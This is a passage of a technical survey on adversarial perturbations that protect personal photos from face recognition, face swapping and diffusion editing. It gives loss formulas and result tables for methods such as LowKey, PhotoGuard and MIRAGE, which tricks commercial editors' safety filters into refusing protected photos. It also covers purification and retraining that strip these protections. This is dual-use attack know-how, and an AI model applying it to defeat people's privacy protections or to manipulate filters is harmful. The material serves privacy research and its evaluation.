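- a left-right flip;
- a brightness shift of up to 0.25;
- a crop of 150 by 150 pixels, enlarged to 160 by 160;
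- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

They used two surrogate models to attack Microsoft's Azure face service, whose own model they could not see. The service named the right person less than 10% of the time when there were 36 decoys for every clean photo and the budget was 0.5. The budget is a multiple of the image's standard deviation, so if the pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, a budget of 0.5 is 30 on the 0–255 scale, far above the usual 8. A person with 50 clean photos would also need 1,800 decoys from other people. With full access to the recognition model, two to four decoys per clean photo were enough at a budget of 0.04. A search may also name a volunteer who has supplied too many of the decoys.

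### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes, another method from 2020, adds perturbations called "cloaks" to photos before the user uploads them. According to Evtimov and colleagues, cloaks that transfer to unknown models require a surrogate model trained on adversarial examples. FoggySight works with ordinary surrogates but needs larger perturbations.

LowKey followed in 2021. Croft and colleagues give its loss, for one surrogate, as

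[ ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖₂² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖₂² ] / ‖f(A(x))‖₂ − γ · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x′ is the perturbed photo, A is the function that finds, crops and resizes the face, and G is a fixed blur. The loop increases this loss, which moves the embeddings of both the sharp and the blurred copy away from the original embedding. LPIPS, a distance between neural-network features, penalises changes that people are likely to see. The blur also makes a random start unnecessary, because the blurred copy's embedding already differs from the original one and so gives a nonzero gradient.

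### When the recognition system crops the face differently

LowKey's loss includes a face detector, but the recognition system may use another one. Croft and colleagues measured how much this matters with seven detectors and 3,000 photos of 300 people. The table shows how often LowKey photos escaped a match at ε = 8 for four of the detectors:

| Detector used to compute the perturbation | System uses MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | CenterFace |
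|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% |

An unfamiliar detector could cut success from 100% to 22%, even though the attack had full access to the recognition model.

The drop in success between detectors is not symmetrical. Perturbations that used OpenCV's crop succeeded at least 90% of the time with all seven detectors, so someone who can use only one detector to protect photos should probably start with OpenCV. Averaging the loss over several detectors' crops raised success on OpenCV to 90% and gave 100% on the other six.

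Even rerunning the same face detector can weaken the protection, because the perturbation slightly moves the box that the detector draws around the face. When Croft and colleagues reran MTCNN on the perturbed photos, LowKey's similarity score rose from −0.58 to −0.30, which means weaker protection. Small random shifts of the crop inside the loop should help.

The resizing method mattered much less. Croft and colleagues found almost no difference between four interpolation methods, with one clear exception. The momentum attack barely worked when computed with nearest-neighbour resizing, leaving the similarity between 0.87 and 0.99. With the other three methods, it brought the similarity below zero.

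### The same loss against single-photo face swaps

A face-swap program that reads identity from one photo also depends on an embedding, so the protector can attack that embedding with much the same loss. Luo and colleagues tested protections that target something else by making swaps from clean and protected photos with five programs and measuring how similar the resulting faces were. A score near 1 means the protection made no difference.

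| Protection | SimSwap | Average of five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative Defense | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| CMUA-Watermark | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| DF-RAP | 0.549 | 0.835 |
| ID-Eraser | 0.419 | 0.547 |

In tests by Croft and colleagues, LowKey's pixel changes at ε = 8 lowered the similarity on ArcFace from 1 to −0.58 when the crop was known. ArcFace is the same kind of encoder that Luo and colleagues discuss, so their conclusion that small pixel changes can't fool modern identity encoders is too strong. The older methods more likely failed because they used the wrong loss, since most of them aimed to disrupt changes of hair or expression. DF-RAP, designed for SimSwap, worked well on SimSwap and poorly elsewhere.

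ID-Eraser does not use PGD. It trains a network to redraw the photo, with the loss

0.15 · cos(f(x), f(x′)) + 0.5 · pixel difference + 1.0 · LPIPS(x, x′) + 0.2 · realism loss

The first term lowers the similarity between the two embeddings, and the others keep the picture realistic and close to the original. Training applies random crops, rotations, flips, resizing and blur before the identity encoder. The protection also worked with commercial software. Tencent's face-comparison service gave swaps from clean photos an average similarity of 76 to the person, compared with 36 for swaps from protected photos.

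### Disrupting an editor's output

Some editors change a face directly, for instance by adding a smile. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, protect against them by making the output as different as possible from what it would have been:

max over δ in the ε-ball of ‖ G(x + δ) − G(x) ‖₂²

G is now the editor's generator. The gradient is again zero at the original photo. Comparing the generator's output with the photo x instead of with G(x) avoids this and needs one fewer pass through the generator, and the attack is nearly as strong.

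They tested StarGAN, which changes hair colour, apparent age and gender, and GANimation, which changes expressions. The iterative attacks took 20 steps of 0.01. An image counted as disrupted if the mean squared error of the output was at least 0.05. The reported errors are too large for a 0–1 scale, so pixel values must run from −1 to 1. A budget of 0.05 is then about 6.4 on the 0–255 scale, and the disruption threshold corresponds to a typical error of nearly 30 per pixel value.

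| Editor and budget | FGSM | Basic iterative | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation, 0.05 | 0% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| GANimation, 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 83.7% |

GANimation is an example of why several steps matter, since single-step FGSM hardly affected it even at the larger budget. The model changes only the parts of the picture that an internal mask selects.

The protector rarely knows which edit the misuser will choose. Ruiz and colleagues treat the instruction c like a random transformation and average the loss over possible instructions:

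max over δ in the ε-ball of [ average over c of ‖ G(x + δ, c) − G(x, c) ‖₂² ]

On GANimation, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, perturbations computed for the same instruction the generator was given disrupted 68.7% of the outputs, compared with 45.7% for those computed for a different instruction. Changing the instruction at each step disrupted 75.6%. Summing the loss over all instructions at every step disrupted only 53.8% and took far more computation.

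They handled blur the same way. If someone blurs the photo before giving it to the generator G, the loss should use G(b(x + δ)), where b is the blur. Changing the type and strength of b at each step worked about as well as averaging over all the blurs. Their printed equation contradicts the text by blurring the generator's output instead of its input, so an implementation should use G(b(x + δ)) instead.

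### Attacking a diffusion model's encoder or its noise prediction

Most open diffusion models first use an encoder, E, to compress the photo into a smaller array called a latent. In training, the program adds random noise n to the latent, and a network N learns to predict that noise:

training loss = average over s and n of ‖ N(z_s, s, c) − n ‖₂²

where z_s is the latent with noise of strength s, and c is the text prompt. When the model generates a picture, a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. *DCT-Shield* (2025) divides the protective losses accordingly into attacks on the encoder, attacks on the noise prediction and combinations of both.

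PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, has two versions. The encoder attack makes the photo's latent resemble that of a plain grey image:

min over δ in the ε-ball of ‖ E(x + δ) − E(grey) ‖₂²

The diffusion attack runs the whole editor, F, and makes its final picture resemble a target:

min over δ in the ε-ball of ‖ F(x + δ) − target ‖₂²

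Computing the gradient through the full diffusion process needs too much memory, so the researchers used only a few denoising steps. Both attacks used ε = 16 and 200 steps of size 2 against Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers compared 60 edits of protected photos with the same edits of the originals, using FID, a distance between two sets of images. FID was 82.6 for random noise, 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the diffusion attack. It is a rough measure with so few images, but other similarity measures gave the same order. When the prompt called for two men in wedding suits, the edit still showed the suits after the encoder attack, though with visible flaws, but not after the diffusion attack.

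PhotoGuard's loop contains no random transformations, and Salman and colleagues warn that cropping or rotating the photo may defeat the protection. The printed algorithms subtract the perturbation from the current image at every step, so the total change can exceed ε, which the standard PGD update prevents.

Anti-DreamBooth, also from 2023, targets personalisation. According to *Location Matters* (2026), it maximises the DreamBooth training loss:

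max over δ in the ε-ball of [ average over s and n of ‖ N(z_s, s, c) − n ‖₂² ]

where z_s now comes from the perturbed photo. DreamBooth itself adds a second term, which *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) describes as a guard against overfitting and against losing the normal meaning of words. The method also fine-tunes a surrogate on the person's photos, since the misuser's model will change in training.

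### Why a higher training loss is not enough

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, found that raising the training loss works poorly as a way to spoil training. The training loss is the squared length of the residual r, the predicted noise minus the real noise, so raising it makes r longer without controlling its direction. If the perturbations push r in a different direction for each photo, the errors do not add up to a consistent fault in the fine-tuned model.

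They therefore push the residuals of all the photos in one direction, that of the residual r_target from a fixed target image:

max over δ in the ε-ball of [ average over s and n of (r · r_target) / ‖r_target‖₂ ]

Suppose r_target is (3, 4), which has length 5. A residual of (6, 8) scores 10, while (8, −6) has the same length and training loss but scores 0.

Park and colleagues compared several losses in the same PGD loop at ε = 12, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four protected photos of each of ten people. Their identity score multiplies the generated faces' similarity to the person by the share of pictures in which a detector finds a face, so a lower score means better protection.

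| Loss | Length of r before fine-tuning | Identity score |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Raise the training loss | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Make r equal to r_target | 33.2 | 0.360 |
| Push r along r_target | 52.1 | 0.069 |

Raising the training loss produced the longest residual but little protection. Exactly matching the target shortened the residual, which made the misuser's training loss lower than for clean photos. With the last loss, the score was 0.338 at ε = 4 and 0.134 at ε = 8, so the smaller budget still gave substantial protection.

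### Face-specific methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods combine losses for the different parts of a face-swap or editing program. In *Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) disrupt face detection, the identity embedding, the layers that pass identity to the generator, and the diffusion model's internal features. They report that protections adapted from image editing are ineffective against diffusion-based face swaps. FaceLock puts a face-recognition model inside the diffusion loop, so its loss depends on whether the edited picture still looks like the person. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) describes FaceLock and warns that ordinary resizing and compression can undermine such protections.

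Other work tries to make the changes harder to see. In *Beauty and the Beast*, Huang and Li (2026) alternate between a diffusion loss and small edits to facial attributes that repair the distortion. *Location Matters* proposes SEAL, which attacks the encoder but changes only a small fraction of the pixels.

None of these losses helps much if the misuser's editor is a commercial service with an unknown model. Nasery and colleagues found that PhotoGuard and two newer methods, computed on an open editor, had very low success against GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok. Their own method, MIRAGE, targets the safety filter that checks a picture before editing it:

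max over δ in the ε-ball of [ sum over i of the average over y of cos(f_i(t(x + δ)), f_i(y)) ]

The f_i are open models that turn pictures into embeddings, and each y is an example of content that the services prohibit. The filter then classifies the photo as prohibited content, and the service refuses to edit it. Each of the 5,000 PGD steps applies one random crop, resizing, blur, JPEG compression or flip. Combining a reduced copy of the whole photo with full-resolution patches in the loss raised the success rate on Grok from 17% to 75% at ε = 8.

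At ε = 16, all three services rejected more than 88% of the protected photos submitted for editing in June 2026. This is the best result here against widely used tools, but it depends on filters that the companies can change at any time. The method gives no protection against an editor without a filter, and a social network's filter might also reject the protected photo.

### PGD compared with trained perturbation generators

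PGD starts from scratch for every photo, whereas a trained generator learns from many examples and then produces a perturbation without computing gradients. Park and colleagues built one called PDM, a small diffusion model that generates perturbations. They first trained it to imitate the results of PGD with their new loss, then trained it on that loss directly. During the second stage, they randomly compressed the protected photos, resized them, added noise to them or left them unchanged. Because these transformations happen during training, they add no time when someone uses the generator.

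The table compares PDM with other methods on photos of 20 people at ε = 12, with times for one photo on a fast consumer graphics card:

| Method | How it produces the perturbation | Time | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 0.443 |
| PhotoGuard | Optimises each photo | 4.3 seconds | 0.151 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Optimises each photo | 92 seconds | 0.311 |
| MetaCloak | Optimises each photo under random transformations | 28 minutes | 0.331 |
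| RID | Trained generator, one pass | 0.26 seconds | 0.362 |
| PDM | Trained generator, 50 passes | 1.04 seconds | 0.061 |

The loss explains more of these differences than whether the method uses PGD or a generator. RID, a generator, gave the weakest protection in the table. In a comparison on ten people, 100 steps of PGD with the new loss scored 0.069 and PDM scored 0.070, but PDM took about a tenth of the time. PGD did slightly better when the perturbations were equally visible.

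A network that generates perturbations needs enough capacity to match PGD. When Park and colleagues trained the same network to produce the perturbation in one pass, the generated faces' similarity to the person was 0.138, compared with 0.128 for PGD and 0.118 for the 50-pass version. A single pattern for all photos protected less well, with a similarity of 0.222.

At full strength, PDM was the most visible method tested, as measured by LPIPS. A weaker version was less visible than all but one of its competitors and still scored 0.084. However, both PDM and PGD depend on the surrogate. On SDXL, a newer model with a different encoder, PDM lowered the identity score only from 0.662 to 0.461, and none of the five older methods tested there lowered it at all.

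For 400 photos, PDM would take about seven minutes, and PGD with the same loss would take a little over an hour. One person can easily wait an hour, and PGD lets them change the surrogate, the loss or the transformations without training a new generator. A trained generator makes more sense for a service that protects photos for many users.

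## Testing whether a protected photo stays protected

A perturbation that works on the saved file may fail after the photo is uploaded, against a different model, or when someone tries to remove it. A useful test has to cover what can happen to the photo after publication.

### Why the protector has the harder task

Someone testing a model's robustness starts after the developer has fixed the weights, so they can try one attack after another, and a single success proves that the model is vulnerable. A protector has to act first, because they can't change a published photo's perturbation once someone has copied it, while the misuser can still choose the model and the processing. The misuser also sees whether the fake looks right and can try again, but the protector usually never learns how well the protection worked.

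In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) describe photo protection as a game with many rounds. In each round, users upload new photos with the best protection available, and a company adds them to the collection its face-recognition system uses. If the company finds a model in round ten that defeats the round-one protection, it can recognise people from their round-one photos and ignore everything newer. Improving the protection later doesn't help, because a face changes little over the years. A perturbation would therefore have to work against every future model. They conclude that only legislation can solve the problem.

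The same order of moves applies to face-swap and editing programs, since they also use photos that are already public. Nobody can therefore guarantee lasting protection, but finding out how soon a particular protection will fail takes measurements.

### What to measure

The tester should decide in advance what "protected" means for one photo. For recognition, it could mean that the person isn't among the system's closest matches. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues counted only the first match, but they point out that police looking for a suspect might be satisfied with a list of 50. For a fake, "protected" could mean that viewers no longer recognise the person or that the picture is too damaged to use.

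The share of photos that stay protected under every kind of processing tested belongs in the report alongside the average, because a misuser can choose the kind that best removes the protection. If three kinds each leave 80% of the photos protected, the share that stays protected under all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The results for the least protected person also belong in the report, because an average can hide people for whom the method does nothing.

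*AEGIS* (2025), which protects 3D facial avatars, shows why it is useful to report results for individual transformations as well as the average. With its less visible version, a recognition model still matched the avatar to the person in 4.83% of cases on average across 49 transformations, but in 11.67% after one denoising filter. After a different denoising filter, the match rate was 10% for this version and 3.33% for the stronger one.

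That difference is also a reason to measure visible damage, since a protection may survive only because it changes the photo more. LPIPS, the feature-based distance that LowKey uses, is a convenient automatic measure, but people should judge the photos too. *AuraMask* (2026) showed 630 participants a photo with and without protection and asked how acceptable the protected one was. The first half saw randomly chosen photos, some blurry or dark. The second half saw five clear portraits, which are closer to what someone protecting their photos would want to post.

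Even if all 20 photos in a test stay protected, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Testing many photos of the same few people doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the results may depend on the face.

### The tests in order

These tests assume that the PGD loop has already passed the earlier checks on its strength. They all use the same photos and the same definition of success.

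| Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Unperturbed photos, put through every treatment used below | The misuser's model already fails on many of them, so the test can't show what the perturbation adds |
| 2. Random changes of +ε or −ε | PGD protects no better than this noise, allowing for differences between repeated runs |
| 3. PGD without and with transformations in the loop | The version with transformations does no better on processed photos, or no longer works on the saved file |
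| 4. Transformations that the loop never used, singly and in sequence | A common one brings the result close to that for unperturbed photos |
| 5. Upload to a real platform and download again | The downloaded photos are no longer protected |
| 6. Models that were not surrogates | On a widely used model, the perturbation does no better than random noise |
| 7. A misuser who knows of the protection and purifies the photos or retrains the model | The result is close to that for unperturbed photos, at a cost the misuser would accept |
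| 8. A misuser who also has clean photos | Adding the few clean photos that a misuser could realistically find restores the result |

The second test is easy to leave out, but noise was a strong baseline in Yang and colleagues' face-swap experiments. The seventh is usually the hardest to pass. Zhang and colleagues divide the processing in such tests into three levels: none, routine operations, and countermeasures aimed at the protection. They report that claims of protection most often fail at the last level.

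To put results on one scale, a tester can compute the share of the protection that a treatment removes:

share lost = (score after treatment − score when protected) ÷ (score for clean photos − score when protected)

Here a higher score means a better result for the person misusing the photos. If the score is 0.7 for clean photos, 0.3 for protected ones and 0.6 for protected ones after treatment, the treatment has recovered 0.3 of the 0.4 difference, so the photos have lost 75% of their protection. To make this figure accurate, the clean photos should go through the same treatment, as with the destruction rate.

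### Ordinary processing and real uploads

A protection that survives each kind of processing separately may still fail when they are applied in sequence. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* tested eight protections on 100 portraits. Four of the protections were designed to prevent image editing, and four to block programs that make a portrait talk. The test compressed the photos as JPEGs and then halved their width and height. The table shows the structural similarity between edits of protected photos and edits of clean ones, where 1 means identical.

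| Protection against editing | Before processing | After compression and shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | 0.513 | 0.881 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.842 | 0.892 |
| FaceShield | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| FaceLock | 0.520 | 0.602 |

DF-RAP is designed to account for social-network compression, and it remained relatively effective under compression alone, but it lost most of its effect when the photo was then shrunk. FaceLock kept most of its effect by this measure, so routine processing doesn't make every method ineffective. FaceShield's score hardly changed, but edits of its protected photos were already close in structure to edits of the clean photos. All four protections against talking portraits weakened. For the strongest of them, Silencer-I, the similarity rose from 0.469 to 0.697.

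The result can also depend on the model that receives the processed photo. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), blurring weakened the protection less against the recognition model CosFace than against another model, SER50. Testing every combination of model and transformation is therefore better than testing the models and the transformations separately.

Testing a protected photo requires uploading it to a real platform, because simulated processing can overstate how well the protection survives. Lv, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Three-in-One*, trained a network to imitate what social networks do to photos and used it while computing perturbations against face-search systems. This improved robustness by up to 33% in simulated processing, but by at most 10% on Facebook, WeChat and Weibo. Both figures are maximums, so the typical gains were smaller.

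Platforms also compress photos by different amounts. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) reports that average compression for large photos was 91% on Facebook, 94% on Instagram and 96% on WeChat, while Flickr applied none. Instagram compressed standard-sized photos by only 32%. The test therefore has to use the same platform and photo size that the protector will use. These figures are old, and platforms change their settings without notice, so a passing result may not hold later.

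Tests with real uploads tend to use few photos because uploading takes time. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) used 20 photos, uploaded and downloaded by hand on five platforms. Its method replaces the face's apparent identity instead of adding PGD noise, so the results give little evidence about whether PGD noise would survive. The test is still a good example to follow, because it used whole photos instead of cropped faces and ran the downloaded copies through commercial face-recognition services.

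### Models that were not surrogates

*AuraMask* retested Fawkes and LowKey on three recognition models, using about 6,500 photos. The table shows how often each model still matched a protected photo to its original.

| Protection | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |

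Croft and colleagues had measured 100% success for LowKey on an ArcFace model when the face detector was known. One likely reason for the difference is that they computed the perturbations on the same model they tested. Matching a protected photo to its own original is also the hardest case for a protection tool. LowKey did better on pairs of different photos of the same person, where it performed about as well as *AuraMask*'s own filters trained against two models.

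The protection weakened when both photos in a pair were protected in the same way. This can happen if someone misuses a protected photo from a person's profile to search a collection of other protected photos. Testing protected photos only against clean ones would not reveal this weakness.

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections against image editors on 2,100 edits of portraits, objects and animals. They computed every perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 steps of PGD and ε = 16. The table shows five of the protections. Its last four columns give the similarity, in decibels, between edits of protected pictures and edits of clean ones. A rise of 3 decibels means the squared error has halved.

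| Protection | Visible change (LPIPS) | Edited with version 1.5 | Edited with version 2.0 | Version 1.5, after JPEG | Version 1.5, after purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGuard | 0.258 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| AdvPaint | 0.338 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| AdvDM | 0.458 | 15.7 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| Mist | 0.460 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.462 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

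Moving to version 2.0 made almost no difference, so a newer model in the same family isn't a demanding test. The purifier, which has a different architecture from the surrogate, weakened every protection. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a perturbation fails to transfer to such a purifier, the purifier redraws the picture without it, and the misuser can then use any editor, including the one that the protector attacked.

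The table also shows why the test should measure visible damage. PhotoGuard kept more of its effect after purification than DiffusionGuard did, but it also changed the pictures much more. Zhao and colleagues consider the distortions in their test at the upper limit of what people would accept in practice.

### Purification of face photos

In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four protections against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes an image generator on photos of one person. They computed the perturbations with full knowledge of the generator, which is the best case for the protector. They then purified the photos, fine-tuned a new model on them and generated 30 pictures for each prompt. The table shows how similar the faces generated from a simple photo prompt were to the real person. The similarity score with clean photos was 0.69.

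| Protection | No purification | Ordinary smoothing filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure, a later diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

By the formula above, ordinary filters removed about half of Anti-DreamBooth's protection, and GrIDPure removed 90%. The filters removed all of the protection from SimAC and DisDiff. HF-ADB resisted purification, so it would have ranked well in a test that measured only how much of the perturbation survived, but it had provided hardly any protection to begin with.

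The scores also depend on the prompt. With Anti-DreamBooth and no purification, 27% of the pictures for the simple photo prompt contained no detectable face, compared with 90% for a prompt that asked for a portrait taken with a good camera. Purification reduced the 90% to between 20% and 30%. These results are for one person, but Chen and colleagues report the same trend for others. They advise against averaging because the scores vary so much between people and prompts. This variation is a good reason to publish the individual results, but it would still be useful to know how often each protection fails over many people.

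The best evidence from human judges comes from art. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). These tools can all hinder models from learning an artist's style. For each of ten artists, half historical and half contemporary, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 18 protected images. Five annotators then compared each generated picture with one from a model trained on unprotected art. They would prefer the picture from protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

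For each of the three tools, after the protected art went through simple processing with existing image software, annotators preferred the picture generated from it more than 40% of the time for the median artist. The results were similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the generator's earlier knowledge of famous painters doesn't explain them. Protection varied widely between artists, and artists can't check in advance how well a tool will work for them.

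Glaze performed poorly even without any countermeasure. Annotators preferred the picture generated from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas the tool's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences between two ordinary fine-tuning programs. Someone misusing the art could therefore weaken the protection by accident.

They also let the forger choose the best of four processed versions for each picture, and the chosen pictures beat those from a model trained on unprotected art. That comparison is less fair, because the unprotected model had only one attempt. If all five pictures were equally good on average, the best would be among the forger's four 80% of the time. The annotators weren't artists, and the test covered artistic styles rather than faces, but the result agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for faces.

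Some newer methods are designed to withstand purification. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) proposes AntiPure, which lowered the similarity score of generated faces to 0.548 after purification. This is a small improvement over CAAT, an older protection that reached 0.585, and PhotoGuard, which reached 0.606.

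Other methods have passed their developers' own tests. In *AEGIS*, two neural restoration programs had no effect on the stronger version of the protection. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) reports only a slight loss of protection after several smoothing filters, and also tests 200 protected photos on two commercial services. But the services' scores measured similarity to a chosen other person, not whether the photo still matched its owner, which is what someone protecting a photo needs to know.

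### Retraining and newer models

A misuser can also adapt the model instead of the photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they perturbed all of that person's public photos with Fawkes or LowKey, then tried to recognise the person in new, unperturbed photos. A standard model had an error rate of 8% for unprotected people and between 55% and 77% for protected ones.

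They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary and protected photos of other people. It learned to produce similar embeddings for both, and its error rate for protected people was no higher than for everyone else. Training a model to resist these perturbations is easier than making it robust in general, because they can't be adapted to the new model. A separate detector recognised protected photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a misuser could also filter them out.

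*Protego* (2025), a newer protection against face recognition, counters that retraining is impractical for a large search engine because people would have to label protected photos by hand. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this by running the protection tool themselves on a public collection of photos that already had names attached. The misuser can do the same with any tool that the public can use. A tool with a secret random element for each user might prevent this, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing one as an open problem.

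Someone who knows nothing about the protection can still defeat it by waiting for a newer face recognition model. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only one of the models tested, its own surrogate. The second version, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its surrogate but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a recognition model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model by OpenAI.

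Switching to a better tool didn't restore protection. When half of a person's photos were perturbed with the first version of Fawkes and half with the second, the error rate on the second version's surrogate model was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them were perturbed with the second.

A new model doesn't always defeat an old perturbation, as the results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 show. The larger failures came with bigger changes in design or training, and nobody can predict when those will come. In the recognition experiments, the model had the advantage of correctly labelled photos and only one person using protection at a time. The protector benefited because the photos faced no unfamiliar face detector and only the first match counted.

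### When the misuser also has clean photos

Recognition is especially sensitive to clean photos because the system needs only one close match. If one stored photo is clean, a new picture of the same person will probably match it closely, regardless of the protected photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single clean photo was enough to break the protection.

A model that learns from all the photos together might need more clean ones before it recovers, so the test should add them gradually. It could start with one clean photo among 20, then use five and ten, which are realistic numbers for most people, and record when the results approach those for unprotected photos.

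### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A person publishes 20 protected photos. The protection survives re-encoding by the platform for 80% of them and purification for 50% of those:

20 × 0.8 = 16 photos protected after the upload

16 × 0.5 = 8 photos protected after purification

Eight photos stay protected and 12 are usable. Multiplying the two figures works only because the 50% refers to the photos that survived the upload. A tester who purified 20 freshly saved photos and found that half survived couldn't multiply them, because perturbations that survive an upload may be weaker than those in fresh files. The purification test should therefore use the downloaded files.

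Whether eight protected photos help depends on how many usable photos the misuser needs. Park and colleagues fine-tuned their models on four photos per person. To leave fewer than four usable, at least 17 of the 20 would have to stay protected, but only 16 are still protected after the upload, so even perfect resistance to purification wouldn't be enough. For recognition, where one clean photo can be enough, 12 usable photos probably mean no protection.

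### Arguments for protecting photos anyway

Protection might still be worthwhile if it makes misuse harder, but removing it takes little computing time. The purifier in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* takes 1.3 seconds per photo, or about nine minutes for 400 photos. The slower one by Zhao and colleagues takes about a minute per photo, or nearly seven hours for 400. Training a face-swap model can take days, so neither delay would deter someone already committed to doing that. Protection may be more likely to deter a casual misuser who doesn't know why the result looks bad and gives up, but these studies measured machine performance and image quality, not whether people give up.

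A related argument is that protection only has to work against untargeted scraping, where a company collects millions of photos with no interest in any particular person. The increase in errors from 8% to at least 55% on a standard model supports this, but the protection lasts only until the company changes its model, which it may do simply to improve accuracy. Making the system robust needn't make it worse for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined an accurate model with a robust one and used the robust model only when the accurate one was unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photos. The combined system was at least as accurate as the better model alone.

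Using a wider set of transformations in the loop has the best experimental support. Croft and colleagues improved success against unfamiliar face detectors by up to 27%, and Lv and colleagues found smaller gains on real platforms. This helps with routine processing, which every published photo goes through. The gains against purification have been modest, as with AntiPure, and a wider set can't include a model that doesn't exist yet. Glaze 2.1, released after Hönig and colleagues reported their results, was designed to resist the specific methods they had used, but artwork already published with older versions stayed vulnerable.

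Collective use could help where individual use fails, but FoggySight needed 36 decoys for every clean photo to work against a commercial service. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that a company can use photos from before the first protection tools appeared. This objection is strong for most adults but doesn't apply to people with no earlier photos online, such as young children. Wide use would also leave many people with both protected and unprotected photos online, and a model trained on this mixture could learn to ignore the perturbations without anyone intending it.
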